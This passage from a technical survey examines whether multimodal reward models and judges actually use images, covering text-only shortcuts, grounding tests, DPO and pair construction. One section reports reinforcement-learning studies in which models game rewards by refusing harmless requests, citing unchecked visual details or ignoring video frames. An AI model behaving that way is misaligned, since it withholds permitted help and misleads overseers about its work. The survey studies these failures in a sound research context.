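To test this, they varied how much image detail the model received. InternVL2 divides an image into sub-images, which they call patches, and encodes each one. Their main experiments allowed up to six patches. Raising the maximum had little effect on same-dataset accuracy. Cross-dataset accuracy generally improved, except for the models trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. Shortcut-failure degradation (SFD), the accuracy a model loses on pairs where the text-only model fails, also generally fell, but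 it barely changed between six and 12 patches.

The flat same-dataset results are to be expected if text already predicts most of the labels. The cross-dataset improvement suggests that access to visual detail matters, but it doesn't establish the account based on information imbalance. More patches give the model more visual information to process, so if quantity were the obstacle, they might have reduced performance. Li and colleagues treat the number of patches as a measure of how accessible fine details are. If so, the experiment supports the narrower claim that models rely less on text when small details are more accessible. But the improvement could also occur because sharper images help a model check a detail such as a tennis ball at test time, without changing how much it had learned from the text.

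Freezing the vision encoder may have made the images even less useful to the reward model, because the encoder couldn't learn to capture details it had missed. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a trainable encoder, so the size of this effect is unknown.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* suggests that freezing the encoder is not the main cause. The encoder was also frozen in the experiment with coordinate plots, yet the model learned to find the right point. In another experiment, the encoder was trainable and the model trained on ordinary geometry problems with real images for 400 steps. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% in one run and 45% in the other. But on pairs of plots that differed in the position of one named point, the share for which the model read both positions correctly fell from 45.5% to about 41%. Making the encoder trainable therefore doesn't guarantee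 that the model will use images better when the reward can rise without such improvement.

### Seeing the evidence and still following the words

A model can also recognise what an image shows and still give the answer that the text makes likely. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with a missing word. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption says that some women are playing on the beach but leaves out the name of the sport. Without the picture, a model would probably fill in "volleyball".

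Fang and colleagues asked the models separately about the soccer, who was playing it, and false alternatives such as women playing volleyball. They compared cases in which the image corrected a wrong guess with cases in which the model kept it. Averaged over four models, performance in the uncorrected cases was lower by 9.8 points on identifying the right activity or object, 10.7 points on relating it to the right people or things, and 33.7 points on rejecting the false alternative.

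The last figure is relevant to reward models because a rejected answer is often a plausible but false alternative. However, the correct reply to every question about a false alternative was "no", so a model that tends to say "yes" would do badly on these questions even if it identified the image's contents correctly.

Fang and colleagues measured how strongly the text favored a model's guess over the correct word. They divided the probability that a model without the image gave its own guess by the combined probability of the guess and the correct word. When a model had answered all the questions about the picture correctly, its completion accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower in cases with a value of at least 0.99 than in the rest. The largest difference comes from ten mistakes in 99 cases at or above that threshold and one in 43 cases below it. Accuracy was about 90% or higher in every group,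 so models that passed the visual checks usually chose the right word.

Small changes in wording could reverse a model's decision. In a caption about a woman holding a mushroom for a girl to smell, replacing "up to her" with "in front of her" weakened the text's influence without changing what the caption said about the picture. Fang and colleagues selected these examples to show that the effect can occur, not to estimate how common it is, and they acknowledge that the rewording may have had other effects.

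This pull comes from the language model's general word probabilities, whereas a text-only shortcut comes from the preference data. The two can conflict, as with POVID's fishing poles, which are likely in a boat but belong to the rejected answer. The captions therefore help explain how a model can detect visual evidence and not use it, but not how it learns a particular dataset's text rule. Fang and colleagues did not test reward models.

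Judge models that write a critique before their verdict may also rely more on that critique than on the image. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studies models that also take audio, and reports that once a model has written its response, its preference between answers depends far more on that response than on the original media. The study considered rewarding a response if swapping the relevant input afterward would flip the preference and swapping the other input would not. A check before training found that every response would have earned zero, so the model could not have learned from this reward. Whether written critiques have the same effect on judges of images remains to be tested.

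### Larger models learn the text rule too

Limited model capacity does not fully explain the shortcut. Li and colleagues trained standard reward models on versions of InternVL2 with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Performance generally improved with size, but all three did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V, where even the largest did no better than guessing. Reweighting the training pairs improved transfer at every size, so models of each size could do better than they did with standard training.

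The geometry experiments in *Same Reward, Different Skills* give another reason to doubt that using a larger model fixes the problem. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on blank grey images achieved 52% of the improvement that training on real images produced. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%, so the larger model could get more of its improvement without learning from the images.

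Fang and colleagues, however, observe that larger models more often rely on the picture instead of a misleading caption. Both findings can hold, because a larger model may be better at both reading images and learning regularities in text. On POVID, either ability is enough to reach a low training loss. Li and colleagues compare models only up to 8 billion parameters, so the behavior of much larger reward models on the same pairs is an open question.

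## How to tell whether a reward model uses the image

Training with images doesn't ensure that a reward model uses them, so developers need to test the trained model. They can remove the image, replace it with a blank or unrelated one, or edit it so that the correct verdict reverses. A poor result on any of these tests is hard to interpret. For example, a model that wrongly accepts the description "next to a tennis ball" may be judging the text alone, or it may have mistaken a cushion in the photograph for a ball.

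### Removing the image

If removing the image sharply lowers accuracy, the model was relying on it, though the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. If accuracy hardly falls, the text alone was enough to predict those labels correctly, though the model may still use the image when it has one.

How much accuracy falls without the image also depends on how much of it came from guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* shows this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions. The raw ratio divides accuracy without the image by accuracy with it. The corrected ratio first subtracts chance accuracy from both, as in the earlier formula for Li and colleagues' reward models.

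| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The image matters more on BLINK than on MathVerse, even though the raw ratios are about equal. Without images, the model barely beats guessing on BLINK, but on MathVerse it keeps two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

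GPT-4o's raw ratios, calculated from the accuracies behind Zou and colleagues' image reliance score, are 0.99 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 0.95 on VL-RewardBench. Correcting for chance accuracy of 50% lowers them to 0.94 and 0.71, so the image matters noticeably more on VL-RewardBench.

The correction is unreliable when accuracy with the image is close to chance. On one set of questions, InternVL3-9B got 29.4% right with the image, compared with 26.8% for guessing. Its corrected ratio was −2.44, with a 95% interval from −18.0 to 6.5. Judges often score near 50% on hard benchmarks, where the ratio would be just as unstable.

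### Blank and unrelated images

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports how often judges changed their verdict on an answer when the image changed. Four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from another question. Four general-purpose open models instead changed fewer verdicts with a blank image (24%) than with one from another question (41%).

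A judge can easily detect a blank image and may reject any answer that comes with one. On chart questions, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 changed 95% of its verdicts when the chart was blank, but it scored a correct answer above one with a misread value only 21% of the time. A high rate of change therefore shows only that the judge responds to whether an image is present. A low rate is more informative, because blanking the image can't change accuracy by more than the share of verdicts that change. LLaVA-OneVision changed 19% of its verdicts on chart questions, so the charts can't have improved its accuracy by more than 19 percentage points.

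Replacing the image with an unrelated one tests whether a reward model uses the image's content. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had a judge describe the images, check each answer's claims against its description, and pick the better answer. They then reversed the order of the answers to see whether the judge still preferred the same one. It was most consistent with the real images, less consistent with a grey square, and least consistent with images from other questions. They suggest that a judge without a picture invents a description that may happen to fit the answers, whereas a judge with the wrong picture describes it correctly and finds that the claims don't match.

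A reward model may change its output when given the wrong image only because the image's topic doesn't match the answers. When the model grades a single answer, the grade should fall if the new image no longer fits that answer. But when it compares two answers and neither fits the new image, there may be no better verdict, so keeping the same preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not settle the matter

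High accuracy is evidence of image use only on a benchmark where text alone predicts the labels poorly. None of the three main benchmarks guarantees this.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built most of *VL-RewardBench* from pairs in five existing collections, including VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Four small judge models each compared the answers in every pair three times, in random order. A pair stayed in only if each model's majority verdict was wrong, which left 3,785 pairs. People then removed pairs with problems such as wrong labels, two wrong answers, or differences only in style, which left 932. The benchmark's other 318 pairs are commercial models' answers to reasoning questions, with the two answers' word counts within 10% of each other. GPT-4o drafted the labels for these pairs, and people checked them.

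This filter removes the pairs on which the small judges' biases lead to the right answer. If those judges tend to favour the fuller answer, it will be wrong in most of the remaining pairs, and the text may again predict the label, but in the opposite direction. Phi-3.5-Vision, which wasn't one of the four judges, got only 22.4% of the benchmark's hallucination pairs right, so always choosing the answer it rejects would score 77.6%. Some of this pattern probably comes from misread images, which a text-only model couldn't exploit. Length alone doesn't explain it, since the differences in word count between chosen and rejected answers centre on zero.

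The benchmark also shares sources with the training data. Li, Wei and colleagues considered every pair in POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V for the benchmark, so the training data of a reward model trained on one of these datasets may include some of the test pairs unless its developers removed them. That might partly explain why, in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on RLAIF-V did so much better on this benchmark than the one trained on MM-RLHF.

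*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) controls for style in some of its 5,211 pairs. For knowledge and mathematics questions, one model wrote ten answers to each question, and each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from that set. But 508 other pairs test for social bias with questions such as whether the person in a picture is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is always "unclear". A reward model that always picks "unclear" gets these right without using the image, and would score about 55% overall if it guessed on the rest. "Unclear" is a sensible answer because appearance can't settle such questions, but picking it isn't evidence that the model uses the image.

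*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. In three of them, the answers contain generated images, so removing all the images would also remove what the judge has to compare. For these tasks, nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues dropped the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. In the fourth task, reasoning about images, some answers include pictures and others are only text. Judges did 27.7 to 49.3 points better when people preferred an answer with pictures than when they preferred one without. A judge can favour answers with pictures without examining what the pictures show.

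Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge that Hu and colleagues tested, got 75–80% of the pairs right, compared with over 90% for people. The gap could come from perceiving the images inaccurately, from biases of this kind, or from both.

### Reversing the truth

Khanbayov and Kurban keep the text fixed and edit the image so that a false statement becomes true. In the sofa example, a correct answer says that the sofa is red, and a corrupted copy says that it is blue. The edit turns the sofa blue. A judge that uses the image should fail the corrupted answer with the original photograph and pass it with the edited one. To allow for judges that react to any change in the file, they also re-encode the original without altering its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

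VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0, and one that is always right has a VGS of 1. A judge that reads every image correctly but always gives the wrong verdict also scores 1, so a high VGS shows that the verdict depends on the image, but not that it is correct.

A low VGS is ambiguous. Suppose the judge's verdict depends on what colour it identifies the sofa as. If it still identifies the edited sofa as red, its verdict should stay the same, however thoroughly it processed the image. The edit may have been too subtle to detect, or the judge may have detected it but given more weight to expectations from the text.

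The second measure, GEDR, is the share of cases in which the judge, given the original photograph, scores the correct answer above the corrupted one. It doesn't require an edited image. If the two answers are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image can't exceed one half, and it will fall below that if it often gives both answers the same score. A GEDR clearly above the text-only rate shows that the judge uses the image. A low GEDR can result from reliance on text, poor visual perception or frequent ties.

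An identity links the two measures. Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, π₂ the same share for edited images, and ε the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. The judge prefers the correct answer exactly when it reads the original correctly, so GEDR = π₁. Its verdict on the corrupted answer changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly, so VGS = π₂ − ε. Therefore

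π₁ − π₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − ε

On 100 chart questions, LLaVA-OneVision had a GEDR of 0.65, a VGS of 0.21 and an ε of 0.03. By the identity, it read 65 of the original charts correctly but only 24 of the edited ones. Its VGS is low mostly because it missed many of the edits, and someone who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that it hardly uses the charts.

### Nine judges, and one puzzling zero

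The table gives each judge's averages over four datasets. The last column is π₁ − π₂, the rate of missed edits.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
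| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The averages weight each dataset equally, although two of them have about 100 questions and the other two have only 16 and 22. GPT-4o's VGS was 0.95 on the set of 22 but only 0.27 and 0.38 on the two larger sets. Gemini-3.5-Flash's lead is better supported, since it had the highest VGS on both larger sets.

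On those two sets, GEDR exceeded VGS for every judge, by 0.32 on average. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed this pattern before they derived the identity that explains it. They then predicted in writing that it would hold for another judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it did on all four datasets.

They call it a false alarm when a judge has a VGS below 0.20 but a GEDR above one half, and count six among the 36 judge-dataset combinations. Four of these have a GEDR between 0.51 and 0.58, which could be luck in samples of this size, although one half is a cautious threshold for judges that often give ties. The other two are convincing. One is Claude-Sonnet-4.5, which has a VGS of 0.19 and a GEDR of 0.71 on HallusionBench, a set of questions about hallucinations and visual illusions.

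The other is Llama-3.2-Vision on questions that show a map of the United States with one state highlighted and ask for that state's capital. It scored the correct answer above the corrupted one in all 22 cases, yet its VGS was 0.00, which by the identity means it missed every edit. This happened because Khanbayov and Kurban convert each score to a pass or a fail. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the pass mark. Its verdicts didn't change with blank or unrelated images either, so every test that altered the image would have made this judge appear to ignore the image.

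### How far the identity can be trusted

The identity holds only if the corrupted answer is as plausible as the correct one. An early version of the map questions failed this condition because the false capital was rarely among the options listed in the question, so judges could rule it out without the image. Fixing this cut the set from 48 questions to 22. One judge still had a text-only rate of 0.64, but the set is too small to distinguish that from one half.

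The identity also assumes that a judge that misreads the original doesn't read the false value instead. This assumption fails when there are only two possible values, because every misreading then gives the false one. Questions in HallusionBench and the set of 16 have only two possible values, so the 100 chart questions are the only large sample to which the identity properly applies. The missed-edit rates in the table are therefore approximate.

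Direct checks gave mixed results. Khanbayov and Kurban asked four open judges to name the relevant detail. On the map questions, the judges' accuracy should have equalled GEDR, but it differed by 0.86 for Llama-3.2-Vision and 0.50 for InternVL3. On the charts, VGS didn't rise with the size of the edit for three of the four judges, and the fourth's curve was almost flat, although larger edits should have been easier to notice. Editing artefacts seem to matter little, since editing an irrelevant part of the image instead of re-encoding the image changed VGS by only 0.025 on average.

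Gemini-3.5-Flash was the only current frontier model among the nine audited. VisualPRM-8B is a trained reward model, but it scores steps of reasoning, and the audit included no model trained on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V. Neither measure reliably predicted how often a judge would choose a wrong answer from several candidates. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest VGS but chose a wrong answer on 42% of the chart questions, far more often than Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did.

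### Separating reliance on text from poor eyesight

For reward models that output a score, the method has to compare the gap between two answers' scores before and after the edit. The change in a single answer's score isn't meaningful, because scores for answers about different images aren't comparable. If the edit turns a red sofa blue, "red sofa" should outscore "blue sofa" with the original photograph, and the order should reverse with the edited one. A model that ignores the image produces the same gap both times, so it ranks the answers correctly for only one of the images, even if one answer is more plausible as text.

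*Same Reward, Different Skills* scores question answering this way, giving credit only if a model answers the same question correctly for each of two images. Without the images, Gemma-3 scored zero, although it kept 73% of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions. A reward model whose scores varied randomly with the image would get both verdicts right about 25% of the time, so only a higher share shows that it uses the relevant detail in the image.

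If the share is low, the next step is to ask the model what colour the sofa is in each photograph. A reward model that only outputs scores can't answer, but the vision-language model it was built from can be asked instead, though it is an imperfect substitute.

| Both verdicts right | Colour named correctly in both images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Usually | The model uses the image |
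| Rarely | Usually | It can see the difference but doesn't score by it |
| Rarely | Seldom | Poor eyesight, possibly along with reliance on text |

In the second case, a text-only model trained on the same pairs can show whether the wording causes the mistakes. If the reward model's mistakes mostly favour the answer that the text-only model scores higher, the reward model is probably following the same text rule. Shortcut-failure degradation (SFD) uses the same comparison. Difficult images can produce part of the effect in SFD, but the colour question has already ruled them out here. In the third case, the test needs repeating with details that the model can name, because a model that can't identify the sofa's colour can only use the text.

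## What happens when the biased reward is used

A reward model with a text-only shortcut can still be useful if the wording it favours correlates with quality in the answers it scores. In best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, those answers come from the model being improved, not from the dataset that contains the shortcut. DPO has no separate reward model, so the model that writes the answers learns any shortcut in the pairs directly.

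### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Li and colleagues tested their reward models on three benchmarks with free-form answers. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognising objects, reading text in images and applying outside knowledge. LLaVA-Bench tests how helpful a model is with instructions and complex reasoning. MMHal-V tests for hallucinations, and its grader sees the image. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers.

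| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

Selecting from 64 answers raised six of the nine scores compared with no selection, including the scores on all three benchmarks for the reward model trained on VLFeedback. But selecting with the model trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, and selecting with the one trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7. The remaining difference, 0.2 points on LLaVA-Bench for RLHF-V, is too small to matter.

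It may seem odd that reward models with such poor cross-dataset accuracy helped at all. A short calculation makes it less surprising. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true quality among the answers to one question, and suppose that the two follow a joint normal distribution. The top-scoring answer of 64 then has a score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and its expected quality is 2.3ρ standard deviations above the average. The same correlation determines pairwise accuracy:

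pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

The POVID model reached 60% accuracy on VLFeedback, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.31 and a gain of 0.7 standard deviations. Its 47.8% accuracy on RLHF-V corresponds to a ρ of −0.07 and a loss of 0.16 standard deviations. So even a weak reward model can be worth using, as long as it is right more than half the time on the answers it is judging. The POVID model's accuracy on InternVL2-8B's answers may differ from both figures.

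The two losses don't prove that the reward models preferred bad answers. If the 64 sampled answers were worse on average than the answer InternVL2-8B gives without selection, picking one at random would also have lowered the score. The table doesn't include a score for random picks. However, reward models trained on the same pairs with Li and colleagues' reweighting method beat the no-selection score on every benchmark, so better answers were available.

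POVID's shortcut could plausibly explain its mixed results. A model that treats unrequested detail as a sign of a bad answer will tend to pick the plainer of InternVL2-8B's answers. Plain answers contain fewer hallucinations but may be less helpful, which fits the higher MMHal-V score and lower LLaVA-Bench score. Comparing the length and detail of the selected answers with those of the rest would test this explanation. The RLHF-V results are harder to explain, because the RLHF-V model did better than the POVID model on the other datasets' pairs but much worse on MM-Vet.

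VLFeedback may have succeeded partly because InternVL2-8B wrote all 64 answers. If its shortcut relies partly on recognising which model wrote an answer, that part has little effect when all the answers come from one model.

Using GPT-4o as the grader could also have helped the model trained on VLFeedback, since GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of responses as GPT-4V, which labelled that dataset. GPT-4o's bias toward informative responses could have exaggerated the POVID model's loss on LLaVA-Bench.

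Li, Fan and colleagues measured hallucinations with CHAIR, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. They had Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters write 16 candidate captions per prompt. The scorer that had learned to rank human captions above model-written ones picked the more hallucinated caption in every best-of-N test. Models wrote all the candidates, so the scorer probably favoured those that read most like human writing, which aren't necessarily accurate.

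Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how well their other scorers worked in use. Two scorers trained on captions with deliberately inserted errors got 66.9% and 68.2% on VL-RewardBench, but the captions they selected had about the same hallucination rate as the model's default captions. A third, trained on the answering models' own successes and failures, got only 61.5%, yet its selections lowered the hallucination rate by 5.1 points. CHAIR also supplied the labels for that scorer's caption pairs, so the gain shows that the selected captions mention fewer absent objects, but not necessarily that they are better overall.

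### DPO with every image removed

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested what DPO learns from images by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, with and without them. The training data was 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of 80,000 pairs with answers from 12 models. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Both versions received the images during the test.

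Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that helps explain how this can happen. They split a model's preference for the chosen answer into two parts:

log π(a⁺ | v, q) − log π(a⁻ | v, q) = T + V

T is the same difference in log-probability when the model has only the question, and V is what the image adds. The DPO loss falls when T + V rises, regardless of which term caused the increase. If the model learns to avoid "next to" phrases regardless of what the photograph shows, as in the sofa example, T rises and V stays the same. If T rises by 2, the answer with the ball becomes about seven times less probable relative to the other answer, even when the photograph contains a ball.

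The experiment shows that Bunny didn't need the images during DPO to learn whatever raises its MMHalBench score. The version trained with images didn't necessarily ignore them. It may have learned something visual that the benchmark didn't measure, or the two versions may have reached similar scores in different ways. Bunny could already interpret images before DPO, so a habit learned from text, such as making fewer claims, could combine with that ability during the test.

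The gain from ordinary DPO with images was also small, raising Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and a comparison between two small gains can easily miss a difference. However, a larger gain was possible on this benchmark, since Wang and colleagues' own method, which adds comparisons between images, reached 2.96 on the same data.

Ordinary DPO was unreliable in their other tests too. On MMHalBench, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 2.19 to 2.14 and raised its hallucination rate from 57% to 65%, though it made hallucinations less common on Object HalBench. Using more pairs didn't steadily improve Bunny's results. *DA-DPO*, a later paper, also reports that ordinary DPO on existing pairs often harms general multimodal ability.

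*DA-DPO* (2026) attributes the harm to an imbalance between easy and hard pairs. The easy pairs may well include those that a text-only rule can decide, but this is an inference.

In later work, Li, Fan and colleagues trained a model with one round of DPO on pairs of its own answers. Its caption hallucination rate fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward model picked the pairs, to 41.4% when an automatic check did, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. So random pairs, which had no informative labels, produced more than half of the largest improvement. A drop in hallucinations after DPO is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the labels were meant to teach, let alone to check the image.

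Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 samples, using the original images and copies with key content masked. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. The researchers conclude that the model separates informative from uninformative images poorly. But the sets can overlap even if masking shifts every representation, so comparing each image with its own masked copy would be more convincing.

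Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) looked at the preference itself in *Context Blindness in DPO*. They gave models an image with a helpful caption, then removed the caption and measured how much the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards shrank. The gap barely changed for DPO and two of its variants. A model that read everything from the image would show the same result, because the caption would add no information. But that explanation fits badly with another of their findings, that models whose preferences depended more on the caption hallucinated less. Still, the experiment removed text and kept the image, so it only partly parallels the Bunny experiment.

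DPO can also make a model rely less on images when the pairs reward this. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs that favoured a factual answer over one based on a misleading image. The trained model followed misleading images less often. In one ordering of the image and the conflicting text, its existing tendency to follow the text grew stronger. Unlike a text-only shortcut, which lets a model ignore the image, these pairs were designed to penalise trusting it.

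### Reinforcement learning with rewards that barely check the image

Selection only chooses among answers a model already gives, while reinforcement learning changes the model to give high-scoring answers more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes skipping the image as a shortcut that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish from real perception. Two experimental studies from 2026 examine such shortcuts during training. Their rewards come from rules and automatic checkers, so the studies show the effect of a reward that barely checks the image, not of biased preference pairs.

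Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models on requests about images that the model should answer if harmless and refuse if risky. They sort the failures into three categories. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusals score well. In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details that it hasn't checked, and in reward-form hacking it gives a stock reply whatever the input. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how often the trained models exploited the reward:

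| What the reward checks | Exploitation rate, 2 billion parameters | Exploitation rate, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output, with a strong incentive to refuse | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Also visual evidence, by matching keywords | 27.7% | 14.1% |

Exploitation of the reward was less common in larger models and in models whose reward depended partly on the answer. Adding the keyword check for visual evidence slightly increased exploitation at all four sizes tested, presumably because a model can name objects without looking for them. On chart questions, where a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, the exploitation rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

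Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but their comparison changes both the task and the checker. They also used the same model as the chart checker and the final judge, so the trained model may partly have learned to score well with that judge.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, rewarding correct answers in the right format. To test how much the model relied on the video, Xu shuffled the frames and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. With this reward alone, that share rose from about 0.75–0.78 to 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve.

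Xu then added a penalty for answers that were still correct after the shuffling. "Reward strength" in this study means the weight of that penalty. The values in the second and third columns below follow from Xu's reward formula and assume the answer is in the right format.

| Penalty weight | Reward for a correct answer that survives shuffling | Reward for a wrong answer | Share of answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
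|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

A stronger penalty made the answers depend more on frame order, but accuracy fell as well. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. The design of the reward could also explain the drop. At a weight of 1 or 2, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, so the model gains by getting some questions wrong. Some correct answers should stay the same, because details such as the colour of someone's coat don't depend on frame order.

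By a rough count from Xu's figures, answers that were correct and changed after shuffling rose from 4% of the total without the penalty to 17% at a weight of 2, while wrong answers rose from 18% to 45%. The penalty may therefore have taught the model to use the order of events on some questions while making it considerably worse on others.

The penalty's effect also depended on when it started. Xu applied a penalty of weight 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in the unpenalised run. Starting before the sharp rise lowered the share of unchanged answers to 0.60, while starting after it left the share between about 0.78 and 0.88. The later run began from a higher level, which explains part of the difference. All of these results come from a single model.

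## Building pairs that text alone cannot separate

Best-of-N selection, DPO and reinforcement learning all pass on whatever rule the reward contains, so several groups have tried to remove text-only shortcuts earlier, while building the pairs. Some match the style of the two answers, usually by having one model write both. Others change the image and keep the text, so that only the image can decide the label. Matching styles takes little work but leaves other differences in wording. Changing the image can rule out every text-only shortcut, but it requires suitable images and may create shortcuts in the images themselves.

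### Sampling both answers from one model

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used one model to write all the answers to a question, keeping the image, question and sampling settings the same and changing only the random seed. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same probability distribution, and a text-only model cannot identify the preferred answer by recognising which model wrote it.

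An open vision-language model then checked the answers claim by claim:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The vision-language model looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
4. The answer loses a point for every claim where "no" is more probable.

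In the sofa example, the answer with the tennis ball would score −1 and the other 0. Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept pairs with unequal scores, at most two per question. The score counts errors and gives no credit for true claims, which favours short answers. To offset this, they dropped pairs with a very short chosen answer until the average difference in length was below one word.

Claim-by-claim scoring made the labels much more accurate. Human evaluators rated the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 66.7% when the labeller graded whole answers against a list of criteria. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on each kind of label and tested it on Object HalBench, which measures how often image descriptions mention absent objects. Before this training, the model hallucinated in 54.5% of its descriptions. The rate was 53.1%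 after training on the whole-answer labels and 20.6% after training on the claim-by-claim labels. Under both labelling methods, a single model wrote both answers in each pair, so matching their style achieves little if the labels are poor.

### What happened when people wrote the chosen answers

Another experiment comes closer to testing the matched sampling itself. It used the questions from RLHF-V, whose chosen answers are human corrections. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of pairs:

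| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Descriptions with hallucinations | Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| RLHF-V's human correction | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| RLHF-V's human correction | RLHF-V's original | 28.5% | 76.4% |

In the middle row, people wrote or corrected every chosen answer and LLaVA-1.5 wrote every rejected one, so authorship alone is enough to predict the label. Yu, Zhang and colleagues note that the human answers were better, yet the trained model hallucinated two and a half times as often. They suspect that the swap introduced shallow patterns, which the model learned instead of using the image.

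That guess is reasonable, but the swap changed more than style. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer. If LLaVA-1.5 wrote that answer, training only has to make the model favor something it already produces occasionally. If the answer is a person's correction of another model's text, much of the training may go into imitating unfamiliar phrasing, which would slow progress even without a shortcut. Having LLaVA-1.5 paraphrase the human answers before training could separate the two explanations. Training a text-only model on each set would also show how well the wording predicts the labels. The experiment measured only how often the final model hallucinated.

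Matching the lengths of the answers in each pair didn't make the resulting reward neutral about length. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the implicit reward of their 12-billion-parameter DPO model to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. They attribute this bias to the implicit reward being a sum over all the tokens of an answer. When they divided the sum by the number of tokens, the selected answers were on average 3.9 words longer than ordinary samples.

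### DT2IT-MRM's five steps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also take both answers from one model, but they vary the model from question to question and use a much stronger labeller. They build most of their pairs in five steps:

1. They collect questions about images, each with a reference answer, from existing training datasets. The questions cover visual understanding, reasoning and safety.
2. For each question, they pick one of six models at random, from GPT-5-chat down to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and have it write several answers at a high temperature, which makes the answers more varied.
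3. GPT-5.2 sees all the answers together with the reference. It writes an answer of its own, weights six criteria for the question at hand, and gives each answer from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted average is the answer's score.
4. If all the answers score low, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better one with the reference in view. If all score high, the original model writes worse ones from a noisy copy of the image.
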